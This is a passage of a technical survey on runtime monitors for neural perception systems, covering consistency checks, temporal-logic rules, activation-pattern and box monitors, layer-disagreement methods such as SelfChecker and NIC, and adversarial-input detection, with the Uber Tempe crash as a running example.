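The second source can also be a geometric calculation instead of another neural network. According to the survey by Rahman and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues used one in 2019 to check image segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They found the edges of the road near the car from the geometry of neighbouring lidar points, and used these edges to label the road surface automatically. They then compared the network's road pixels with these labels to estimate its accuracy during the drive. The drone project in the previous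 section also used a second sensor in place of human labels, but only to collect training data, whereas here the sensor stays on the vehicle and the comparison continues in operation.

The car in Tempe also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The results support having an independent second system that can brake, which does more than a monitor that only compares two outputs.

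A monitor can also get a second answer from the same network by changing the input in a way that should change the output predictably. Yang and Patras introduced mirror error in 2015 for programs that locate the parts of an object, such as a person's joints. The network processes a picture and its mirror image, and the monitor flips the second answer back and measures the distance between the two answers. Suppose the network places an elbow 120 pixels from the left edge of a picture 300 pixels wide. In the mirror image, it should place the elbow at 180. If it places it at 170, flipping back gives 130, and the mirror error is 10 pixels. Rahman and colleagues report that mirror error, which can be calculated without ground truth, correlated strongly with the true error.

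Ramanagopal and colleagues point out that engineers could instead use the mirrored image to improve the answer by combining the two outputs. The combined detector would still need a monitor, but it would already have used much of the disagreement to produce its answer. Kalita and Singh's 2026 consistency check, described in the first section, is a more recent method related to mirror error.

### Rules in temporal logic

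Model assertions can be any piece of code. Researchers in runtime verification preferred to write such rules in a formal language, as they do for ordinary software, but existing languages were poorly suited to object detectors. Signal temporal logic, which is common in control systems, describes a fixed set of numerical signals, such as speed and steering angle, whereas an object detector produces a varying number of boxes per frame, each with a class, a confidence and a position. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, which Dokhanchi and colleagues published in 2018, therefore added expressions for "every object in this frame" and "some object in that frame", and a way to mark a moment in time so that a rule can refer back to it. A later extension let rules refer to the areas and overlaps of boxes.

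Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a monitor for this extended language. One of their rules can be written, slightly simplified, as

One check across video frames requires that any object detected with a probability above 0.8, away from the image edges, was also detected in the previous frame with a probability above 0.7.

If the detector reports an object with a confidence above 0.8, and the object is not close to the edge of the image, then the detector must have reported the same object in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. The edge condition prevents false alarms for objects that have just entered the image. A separate tracking program identifies objects across frames, so a tracking error can also break the rule.

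Like the flicker assertion, this rule raises an alarm when an object appears, but not when one vanishes. It also raises a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, because the detector correctly reports her away from the edge of the image although she wasn't in the previous frame. One of the researchers' own test scenarios involves a partly hidden pedestrian who suddenly crosses the road.

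Another of their rules is meant to require that an object's box overlap its own box in the previous frame by at least 30%, but the printed formula is too weak. It requires only that the previous frame contain some object id₂ for which "if id₂ is the same object, the boxes overlap" is true. Any different object satisfies this, because the "if" part is then false. So whenever the previous frame contains a different object, the rule holds however far the first object has moved. Replacing "if … then" with "and" would fix the formula.

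Balakrishnan and colleagues ran PerceMon on a standard detector and tracker in CARLA, a driving simulator, and measured only its speed. Checking a frame took about 0.007 milliseconds with two objects and 0.5 to 0.6 with ten. That is fast enough to keep up with a camera, but the time grows exponentially with the number of objects a rule relates to one another. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) introduced an even more expressive logic, whose rules can take a lot of computation to monitor for a similar reason. A violated rule may not mean a wrong output, however expressive the logic or fast the monitor, and the PerceMon tests did not report the precision or recall needed to judge how often it does.

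### Shared errors and unresolved disagreements

Checking a rule such as "find every pedestrian" requires ground truth. The rules in this section avoid that by comparing outputs with one another, so they all miss an error that is the same in every output. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their system's checks will reveal an object that the detector never detects. In Tempe, a check on labels would have flagged the software's repeated changes in how it classified the woman. If the software had classified her as a vehicle throughout, the check would have flagged nothing, and the software would presumably have kept predicting that she was travelling along the next lane.

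A second source helps less the more often both sources fail together. Suppose a camera detector misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians and a lidar detector also misses 100 of the same 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss about ten of the same pedestrians, and comparing the detectors will reveal about 90 of the camera's 100 misses. If both miss the same 60, perhaps because those pedestrians are far away or half hidden, the comparison will reveal only 40. Two side-by-side cameras that feed the same detector are likely to share more errors than a camera network and a check based on lidar geometry.

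A disagreement between two sources doesn't show which one is wrong. In the same example, with independent errors, the comparison produces 180 disagreements. The camera detector missed someone in 90 of them, and the lidar detector was wrong in the other 90. As a monitor of the camera detector, the comparison has a precision of 50%. A designer could make the car brake whenever either source reports an obstacle, but it would then brake for every false detection by either of them. More sources, and more tests between them, can narrow down which source is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* addresses this, as does a later section on what can be proved about monitors.

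### Reaction time

Single-frame inconsistencies are common and often harmless, so a monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting until an inconsistency has lasted for several frames. Suppose each frame independently has a 2% chance of containing a spurious inconsistency. At ten frames per second, a monitor that reacts to every inconsistency would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. If it waited for three in a row, it would raise one about every three and a half hours. The real gain would be smaller, because whatever causes a spurious inconsistency, such as a lamp post in front of a parked car, usually affects several frames in a row.

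Waiting for more frames lengthens the reaction time, which Cheng and colleagues define as the time between a prediction error and its detection by the monitor. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 72 km/h, about the speed of the Uber car, covers two metres per frame. Suppose it can brake at 7 metres per second squared and the detector loses a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. If the car brakes at once, it stops after 28.6 metres. If it waits for two more frames, it travels four metres before braking and hits her at about 22 km/h. The flicker assertion, with its window of ten frames, can take up to 0.8 seconds to detect a gap, because it has to wait for the box to return. The car travels 16 metres in that time and hits her at about 51 km/h.

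Rules in temporal logic can also delay the verdict. PerceMon accepts rules that refer to later frames as well as earlier ones, and stores frames until it can evaluate the rules. If a rule refers to a frame five frames ahead, its verdict comes half a second late at ten frames per second.

The Uber car's software also had a waiting period. When it detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it suppressed the braking for one second while it checked the hazard again or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms. In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it. After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. The company told the NTSB that hard braking for falsely detected emergencies had not increased, although it had improved other parts of the software in the meantime.

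## 2018 to 2026: recording how neurons behaved in training

Activation monitors check a network's internal activations rather than comparing outputs with one another. Engineers first run the training images through the trained network and record the activations of one or more layers. The monitor then flags any later input whose activations do not fit that record.

A new image almost never reproduces a training image's activations exactly, so the monitor has to accept a region around the recorded vectors. Too small a region causes false alarms, and too large a region lets errors through. Much of the research has therefore concerned the region's shape and size, and which layers to monitor.

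### Patterns of active neurons

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced each activation to one bit, which is 1 if the activation is above zero and 0 if ReLU has set it to zero. They watched a layer close to the output, because neurons there generally respond to high-level features of an image. Their method has four steps:

1. After training, run all the training images through the network again.
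2. For each class, store the activation patterns of the images that the network classified correctly.
3. Enlarge each set with every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons. The number of neurons in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance.
4. In operation, look up the new input's pattern in the set for the predicted class, and raise a flag if it is not there.

Suppose the watched layer has three neurons, and every training image of some class produced the pattern 001. With γ = 0, the monitor accepts only 001 for this class. With γ = 1, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000. With γ = 2, it accepts every pattern except 110, and with γ = 3 it accepts all eight and is useless. In a real layer, the monitor accepts a much smaller share of the possible patterns. Forty neurons can form about 1.1 trillion patterns, of which only 821 are within a distance of two from any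 given pattern.

The monitor stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph in which each node tests one bit and the result determines the next node, until the path ends in "yes" or "no". For the set with γ = 1 above, if the first bit is 1, the path ends in "yes" only if the second bit is 0 and the third is 1. If the first bit is 0, the path ends in "yes" if the second bit is 0, and otherwise the third bit must be 1. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains.

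The program can also enlarge the set easily, by ignoring each bit in turn and combining the results. For example, 001 becomes "anything, 0, 1", "0, anything, 1" and "0, 0, anything". But in practice the diagrams can handle only about 200 neurons. For wider layers, Cheng and colleagues proposed watching only the neurons that most influence the predicted class's score, measured by the derivative of that score with respect to each activation. In the last hidden layer, that derivative is usually the weight connecting the neuron to the class.

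They tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits, monitoring a layer of 40 neurons. The classifier was wrong on 1.19% of the validation images. With γ = 0, for example, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and the classifier was wrong on 10.70% of those. These figures imply that the monitor caught 69% of the errors, since the flagged errors made up 0.82% of all images.

| γ | Images flagged | Precision | Recall |
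|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

Increasing γ makes each flag more likely to be correct, but the monitor misses more errors. Cheng and colleagues suggest raising γ until a flag on labelled validation images is likely to mean an error. This rule favours precision over catching errors, and with γ = 2 the monitor misses five out of six wrong answers.

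A second test used traffic signs, with a monitor that covered only the stop sign class and recorded a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. As γ rose from 0 to 3, the share of images flagged fell from 32.92% to 4.58%, and the share of flagged images that the network had misclassified rose from 10.13% to 54.54%. The paper gives no error rate for stop signs alone, so the monitor's recall is unknown. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test on 240 images, in which case 54.54% is six of eleven flagged images.

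Cheng and colleagues emphasise that when the monitor raises an alarm, the pattern is always outside the record, and that a purely statistical detector cannot offer this certainty. But an alarm does not mean that the network's answer is wrong. With γ = 0, the network had classified 89% of the flagged digits correctly. A later section covers stronger guarantees for these monitors.

### Boxes around the recorded values

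An on-off pattern treats activations of 0.01 and 10 as the same. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead recorded each neuron's lowest and highest activation. Together, these ranges form a box. According to the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, another group independently had the same idea at about the same time, for use in formal verification.

One box per class can be too coarse, because the vectors of a class often form several separate groups. Henzinger and colleagues divide them into clusters with the k-means algorithm, which places k centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest one. They increase k until another cluster brings little improvement, then draw a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a prediction if the new vector lies inside at least one box of the predicted class.

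The paper illustrates this with a watched layer of two neurons and two classes, called A and B here, with one cluster each.

| Class | Activations recorded in training | Range of neuron 1 | Range of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| B | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

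If a new input produces the activations (0.40, 0.50), the monitor accepts a prediction of class A and flags a prediction of class B. If the activations are (0.20, 0.40), it flags either prediction. A monitor based on on-off patterns would accept both inputs for either class, because both inputs activate both neurons, and so did at least one training image in each class.

To test the boxes, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on only some of the classes in a dataset, from two up to all but one, and then presented test images from every class. The datasets contained images of digits, clothing, traffic signs and small photographs. A network can only predict classes it was trained on, so it always misclassified images from the other classes. Flagging a misclassified image of a known class also counted as a success, so the results do not separate detection of unfamiliar images from detection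 of ordinary errors.

Softmax confidence, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, did badly when the network had learned few classes. For the boxes, the researchers also tried adding the test images of known classes to the record. This necessarily removed the false alarms, because the monitor accepts every image in its record. It often barely reduced the detection of unknown classes, so a larger record may be a way to avoid false alarms with little loss of detection. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, which was too few, so the researchers had to use coarser clusters and enlarge the boxes by 10%.

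A box stores two numbers per neuron, however many training images there are, and checking a vector takes two comparisons per neuron. The on-off method ran out of memory, at 8 GB, on a layer of 84 neurons. The researchers could therefore compare the two methods' resource use only on the smaller network, where they monitored four layers with boxes and one with on-off patterns. The table gives the times for the digits.

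| | On-off patterns, one layer | Boxes, four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Not needed | 159 seconds |
| Building the record from 60,000 images | 48 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Checking 10,000 images | 17 seconds | 2 seconds |

The paper's text compares 8 seconds with 48, but its table of run times lists clustering separately. With clustering included, the boxes took more than three times as long to build. They were faster in operation, where a check took about 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1.7.

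A box ignores relationships between neurons. If two neurons always had nearly equal activations between 0 and 1 in training, their box would still accept 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. Henzinger and colleagues tried "octagons", which also limit the sum and difference of each pair of neurons and would reject this combination. But a tighter shape also excludes more inputs that the network handles correctly, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. Octagons in one layer detected fewer unknown digits than boxes in four layers, raised more false alarms and took 121 seconds instead of 2. This suggests that watching more layers is a better use of computation than refining the shape, although the difference in layers means the test did not compare the shapes directly. The researchers also tried balls, which were too coarse because a ball has the same radius in every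 direction, while some neurons vary much more than others.

### Adjusting the fit

Clustering reduces the empty space inside the boxes, but Henzinger and colleagues did not measure by how much. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) divide the box around all the vectors into equal cells and count how many the smaller boxes touch. In their example, five vectors from a layer of two neurons give a five-by-five grid. A box around three of the vectors touches four cells, and a box around the other two touches three. Together they touch 7 of the 25 cells, a coverage of 0.28, compared with 1 for the single large box.

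Low coverage alone doesn't make a good monitor, because if every cluster contains a single vector, each box shrinks to a point and the monitor rejects almost every new input. Wu and colleagues therefore also draw boxes around the activations of training images that the network misclassified. The monitor accepts an input if its activations lie only in boxes from correctly classified images, returns "uncertain" if they lie in boxes of both kinds, and rejects it otherwise.

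In their example, one class has two clusters of right answers. Both activations are roughly between 0.06 and 0.22 in one cluster, and between 0.61 and 0.79 in the other. The wrong answers lie in between, from 0.28 to 0.39. With a separate box for each cluster, the monitor rejects inputs that resemble the known errors. A single box around all the right answers would also enclose the wrong ones, and the monitor would return "uncertain" for those inputs instead. Many uncertain verdicts therefore indicate that the boxes are too coarse, or that the network does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

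Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for a digit classifier, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve clustering settings, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. With coarse boxes, the monitors raised few false alarms but accepted many of the clothing images. Finer clustering reduced the number accepted. The best setting varied between digits, and for four of the ten the choice made no difference. The researchers recommend choosing the setting separately for each class and layer, which adds to the work of building a monitor.

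Another approach is to allow a few neurons to leave their usual range. A box monitor flags an input if even one neuron does so, which becomes more likely as it watches more neurons. *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, published in 2021 by Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, describes each neuron by the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its recorded activations. A neuron's usual range runs from μ − κσ to μ + κσ, and the monitor flags an input only if more than α neurons are outside their ranges, as the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues explains. A single extreme training image affects these ranges much less than it can affect a box.

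To see the effect of α, suppose a layer has 84 neurons whose activations are independent and normally distributed, and κ is 3. Each neuron then leaves its range on 0.27% of ordinary inputs, and at least one does so on about 20%. If the monitor tolerates two violations, it flags only about 0.2% of ordinary inputs. Real neurons are not independent, so the benefit would be smaller. The tutorial also warns against assuming a normal distribution. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most one value in nine lies more than three standard deviations from the mean.

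Hashemi and colleagues report that their method outperformed interval-based monitors. Members of the same group extended activation monitoring from classifiers to object detectors in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) then combined the Gaussian ranges with the boxes.

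The tutorial describes two further compromises. One uses two bits per neuron instead of one to distinguish four ranges of activation, but the Hamming distance between two patterns then no longer has a physical meaning. The other monitors only neurons whose values before ReLU were always positive, or always negative, for a given class, and counts how many deviate.

### Choosing the layers

The early monitors checked layers with a few dozen neurons near the end of the network. Most layers of an image network are convolutional, meaning they consist of channels that each apply one small filter at every position in the image. A layer with 512 channels and 28 × 28 positions has more than 400,000 activations, far too many for a binary decision diagram. Recording each position separately would also make the monitor react whenever a familiar object appeared in a different part of the image.

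Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, solved this by keeping only the highest activation in each channel and converting it to 1 if it exceeds a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The layer above then gives a 512-bit pattern. They stored the patterns of all the training images instead of building a decision diagram, and used a graphics processor to find the one nearest to the new pattern. The monitor's score is the Hamming distance between the two.

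Olber and colleagues' program chooses the layers automatically. It measures how well each layer separates the training images from a validation set of unfamiliar images, selects the best three to nine layers, and combines their results, for example by majority vote. The final test uses a third dataset, because a monitor tuned on one kind of unfamiliar image may fail on another. Using seven datasets, they ran 308 such experiments on two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

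The method's average AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images was 0.914 on VGG-16 and 0.857 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.884 and 0.856 for the best competing methods. The difference on ResNet-50 is negligible, especially because the researchers chose the settings for this comparison based on how they performed in the same 308 experiments. The method was weaker on some data. For VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 0.836, while ODIN, a refined version of softmax confidence, reached 0.915. Processing an image took 8 milliseconds with VGG-16 and 15 with ResNet-50, which is fast enough for video.

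Olber and colleagues found no layer that was best for every network and dataset. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the output layer worked best on digits, but the fourth-from-last layer usually worked best on clothing. Experiments with a recent version of the box monitor show that the best layer also depends on what the monitor is supposed to detect.

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) describe each channel by its lowest and highest activations and the share of positions at which it is active. They add the activations of the layer just before the output. Clustering works poorly with so many numbers, so they form clusters using only the shares of active positions, then draw a box around each cluster using all the numbers. The monitor's score is the number of bounds that a new input violates in the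 best-fitting box of the predicted class. Unlike a verdict of "inside" or "outside", this score gives engineers a threshold to adjust.

When the network is unsure of the class, the best-fitting box may belong to the wrong class. The researchers therefore also calculate a score for every class and average the scores, weighted by the softmax probabilities. If the network assigns an image probabilities of 80% for cat and 20% for dog, and the image violates 3 bounds for cats and 10 for dogs, its score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4.

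For a network trained on CIFAR-100, adding three groups of convolutional layers to the layer before the output raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.900 on very different images, such as textures and house numbers, but lowered it from 0.796 to 0.771 on photographs of other kinds of objects. Earlier layers respond to colours, edges and textures, which these photographs share with the training images, so those layers added mostly noise. Yahiaoui and colleagues chose the last two groups for the CIFAR datasets and the last one for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table compares the averaged score with softmax confidence and with the best of ten other methods in each row.

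| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Boxes | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 0.778 | 0.887 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Very different | 0.852 | 0.951 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 0.803 | 0.800 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Similar | 0.760 | 0.786 | 0.814 |

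The boxes clearly improved on softmax confidence when the images were very different, but improved on it much less when they were similar, and not at all on CIFAR-100. They did better on similar images with vision transformers, newer networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. With one trained on ImageNet, the boxes had an AUROC of 0.823, compared with 0.735 for softmax confidence and 0.801 for the best other method.

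Researchers who do not use boxes have also continued to use training records. In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) record each neuron's activation and its influence on the network's decision. They report that their detector beat 21 earlier methods on three image benchmarks. Like the tests by Olber and colleagues and Yahiaoui and colleagues, these benchmarks measure how well a detector recognises unfamiliar images, not how well it catches the network's errors, which a later section covers.

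### Asking a person about flagged inputs

All these records stay fixed after training, so if a robot moves into a home with objects it was not trained on, the monitor will flag the same objects every day. In *Into the Unknown*, Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021) proposed active monitoring, in which a person labels the flagged inputs and both the monitor and a copy of the network adapt to the labels.

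Their monitor replaces the box's yes-or-no verdict with a distance. For a cluster with centre c, whose box extends rᵢ in the direction of neuron i, the distance of a new vector p is

d = maxᵢ |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ.

For simplicity, assume that the centre of class B's box in the earlier example is in the middle, at (0.02, 0.33). The box extends 0.02 either side of the centre for the first neuron and 0.06 for the second. A new vector (0.03, 0.45) is half a radius from the centre for the first neuron and two radii for the second, so its distance is the larger value, 2. With several clusters, the monitor uses the smallest distance. The threshold for each class starts at 1, which is roughly the edge of the box, and the monitor requests a label when the distance is greater.

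If the person confirms the network's answer, the alarm was false. The monitor does not adapt at once, but only when fewer than 90% of its alarms are justified. It then recalculates the cluster centres and raises the threshold d* for that class to

d* + (d − d*) · n* / n,

where n is the number of examples collected for the class and n* is the number that counts as enough to learn a new class. If d* is 1, d is 2 and n is twice n*, the new threshold is 1.5. The more examples the system has, the less a single false alarm changes the threshold.

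If the person gives a different label, the system keeps the image as a training example. Once it has enough examples of a new class, it takes a copy of the network, replaces the last layers with ones that include the class, and retrains it. For the digits, 300 examples were enough. The system also retrains if the network's precision on known classes falls too far. The retrained copy supports the monitor and does not replace the original network.

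Lukina and colleagues tested this on five datasets, with networks initially trained on about half of the classes. They limited questions to 5% of the dataset, or 10% for the set of letters and digits. Monitors based on ordinary boxes and on softmax confidence used the same retraining procedure but did not adapt their own thresholds. The table gives the precision of each monitor's alarms. The last two columns compare the adapted network's accuracy with that of a network trained on all the classes from the start.

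| Images | Distance | Boxes | Softmax confidence | Accuracy, adapted | Accuracy, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Clothing | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Photographs | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Traffic signs | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Letters and digits | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

On four of the five datasets, the distance monitor had the highest precision and made the fewest queries. But with fewer queries, the network may learn less. On the letters and digits, it learned 42 of the 47 classes with the distance monitor and all 47 with either of the others. Adaptation worked nearly as well as full training for digits and traffic signs, but much less well for photographs, where the adapted network was right only 54% of the time.

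These precision figures are probably higher than in most real applications, because about half of the images initially belonged to unknown classes.

The experiments also assume that someone is always available to give the correct label immediately. On a laptop processor, retraining the network for a new class of photographs took about four minutes, and rebuilding the monitor took another 41 minutes. For the digits, the two steps together took less than a minute and a half. Lukina and colleagues suggest that a system with urgent tasks should postpone such updates until a noncritical period.

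## 2019 to 2026: disagreement between the layers of one network

Activation monitors check whether the values in a layer resemble those seen in training. A related group of monitors checks whether the layers of one network support the same answer. Later layers respond to more abstract features than early ones, so a correct answer usually develops gradually from layer to layer. If most of the earlier layers point to one class and the network outputs another, the output is suspect.

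*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) built on research by Kaya and colleagues into "overthinking", in which a network reaches the right answer in an intermediate layer but then outputs a wrong one. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier of handwritten digits mistakes a 6 for a 1, although the activations in its second and third layers resemble those for a 6. The same classifier correctly recognises a 3 even though its third layer's activations are closer to those for a 2. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a single layer disagreed would therefore sometimes flag correct answers.

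### Reading a class from each layer

An intermediate layer outputs activations, not a class, so the monitor first has to work out which class those activations favour. *DISSECTOR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) does this with sub-models, small classifiers that engineers attach to several intermediate layers and train to predict the class from each layer's activations. If the network can handle an input, support for its final class should grow from layer to layer. For each new input, the monitor compares the probability that each sub-model assigns to the final class with the probability it assigns to that class's strongest rival. It then combines the results into one score, giving later layers more weight.

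SelfChecker, the monitor built by Xiao and colleagues, needs no sub-models. It works in five steps:

1. For each layer and class, estimate from the training images how densely that class's activations occupy each region of the layer's possible values.
2. For a new input, take the class with the highest density at the layer's activations as that layer's inferred class.
3. For each class the network can predict, use validation images to find the combination of layers whose vote best identifies errors.
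4. Raise a provisional alarm if at least half of the selected layers infer a class other than the network's answer.
5. Use another selection of layers to suggest an alternative answer. If the suggestion is the same as the network's answer, cancel the alarm. If there was no alarm but the suggestion differs, raise one.

The first step uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each recorded value and averages the curves. For one neuron with recorded values x₁ to xₘ, the density at x is

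f(x) = (1/mh) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h),

where K is the bell curve and h sets its width. A box treats every point inside it alike, whereas the density is highest where training images were most common.

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares neighbouring layers. From images that the network classifies correctly, it learns invariants, the programmer's term for conditions that should hold whenever a program runs. It attaches a classifier to each layer, as DISSECTOR does, and records which outputs normally occur together in two consecutive layers. It also learns the usual activations of each layer separately. A support vector machine trained only on normal examples learns each of these patterns, and another combines the results into a verdict.

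### An example with four layers

Suppose a network with four hidden layers sorts photographs into birds, bats and dogs. It labels two photographs "bird" with 95% confidence, but one shows a bird and the other a dog. The table gives the probabilities from classifiers attached to the four layers, in the order bird, bat, dog.

| Layer | Photograph of a bird | Photograph of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 |
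| 2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 |

Softmax confidence can't separate these two cases, but a score similar to DISSECTOR's can. At each layer, let p be the probability of "bird" and q the highest probability of any other class. The layer's support for "bird" is p/(p + q). Across the four layers, support is 0.47, 0.67, 0.84 and 0.96 for the bird, and 0.25, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.67 for the dog. With layer weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average is 0.82 for the bird and 0.36 for the dog, so a threshold of 0.6 would flag only the dog.

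SelfChecker instead counts how many layers agree with the network's answer. If the densities favour the same classes as the probabilities in the table, the layers infer bat, bird, bird and bird for the first photograph, and dog, dog, dog and bird for the second. Three of the four layers agree with the network's answer for the photograph of the bird, but only one does for the photograph of the dog, so SelfChecker flags the latter.

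NIC checks each step from one layer to the next. The change from bat to bird in the first photograph is common in training, because both animals have wings and an early layer may not yet distinguish them. A change from dog to bird is very unusual, so NIC flags the second photograph.

### Results on ordinary errors

Wang, Xu and colleagues report that DISSECTOR achieves an average AUROC of 0.894 and takes 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds per input. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) lists DISSECTOR among the monitors that researchers have tested on the network's own errors, the most important test for a runtime monitor.

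Xiao and colleagues tested DISSECTOR and SelfChecker on the same errors, using networks with 8 to 20 layers and four sets of small images. The table shows their results for VGG-16, the only network they report for all four sets. "False alarms" is the share of correct answers that were flagged.

| Images | Network accuracy | DISSECTOR, recall | DISSECTOR, false alarms | SelfChecker, recall | SelfChecker, false alarms |
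|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.9% | 68.1% | 0.3% | 74.3% | 0.3% |
| Clothing | 93.8% | 48.5% | 4.2% | 46.9% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 53.8% | 4.5% | 49.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8% | 82.8% | 23.8% | 84.2% | 6.6% |

Across all ten combinations of images and networks, each monitor caught about 60% of errors, but SelfChecker flagged 2.0% of correct answers and DISSECTOR 7.7%. Part of this difference may come from DISSECTOR's threshold, which Xiao and colleagues had to choose because its developers had not specified one. SelfChecker's fifth step also helped. For a 20-layer network on the clothing images, it cut false alarms from 323 to 91 and lost only 26 of 402 correct alarms.

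The comparison does not include softmax confidence, which Xiao and colleagues considered unreliable because 63% of VGG-16's wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had a confidence above 80%. But, as the first section explained, a confidence threshold can still be useful when many wrong answers have high confidence, so the experiments do not show whether SelfChecker beats the simplest baseline.

SelfChecker took 35 milliseconds per image on average and DISSECTOR took 50. The DISSECTOR paper reports a much shorter time, but that excludes computing the sub-models' probabilities. ConfidNet, which predicts failures with a second network, took about one millisecond. It caught 54% of errors and flagged 4.0% of correct answers. SelfChecker's layer comparison did modestly better but used about 30 times the computation.

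Xiao and colleagues also tried SelfChecker on two networks that steer cars. These networks output a steering angle rather than a class, so the layers could not vote. Instead, SelfChecker raised an alarm when densities were unusually low. It caught 99% of the anomalies for one network and 93% for the other. But the reported scores imply that about two thirds of its alarms were false for the first network and three quarters for the second.

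### Invariants as a defence against attacks

Ma and colleagues designed NIC to detect adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to make the network give a wrong answer. They tested it on 11 kinds of attack and 13 networks.

| Images | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100% | 2.5% to 3.8% | 3% to 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% to 100% | 3.8% to 4.2% | 8% to 9% |
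| ImageNet | Mostly above 90% | 7.2% to 14.6% | 18% to 28% |

The table covers attacks that calculate small changes to an image. NIC detected every example of attacks that added visible content, such as patches, but it also flagged up to 15.9% of clean ImageNet images in those tests.

NIC adds little running time because it reuses activations that the network computes anyway. Its false alarms on ImageNet are a bigger problem. If one image in 1,000 were an attack and NIC caught every attack, it would still raise between 72 and 146 false alarms for each correct one.

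Comparing layers was most useful against Trojan attacks, in which someone modifies a network so that any image with a certain patch receives a chosen label. In a face recognition network with 2,622 possible names, one layer correctly favoured the actor Mark Pellegrino for a patched photo of him, but the next strongly favoured A.J. Buckley, the attacker's chosen label. Checking pairs of layers detected all the patched faces in this test, while checking each layer's activations separately detected only 46%. The separate checks worked better against most attacks that change many pixels slightly, because these attacks disturb the first few layers.

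An attacker who knows about the monitor can try to fool the network while still satisfying the invariants. Ma and colleagues simulated such an attack against three versions of NIC that voted on each image. With no practical limit on its strength, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on digits and CIFAR-10. But creating each altered image took about 1,200 seconds instead of one second, and people could no longer recognise many of the images.

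These experiments don't measure how well NIC detects ordinary errors. An attack may cause an abrupt change between layers that an ordinary error does not.

### Changing the input or the network slightly

A monitor can also test whether an answer is stable by slightly changing the input. *VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) compresses an image, discarding some detail, and runs both versions through the same classifier. If the two outputs differ by more than a threshold, the monitor treats the image as adversarial. The change must preserve the true class while removing details that an attacker may have added. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) extends the method to image sequences and reports that compression works against digital alterations, while changes in brightness work against physical ones.

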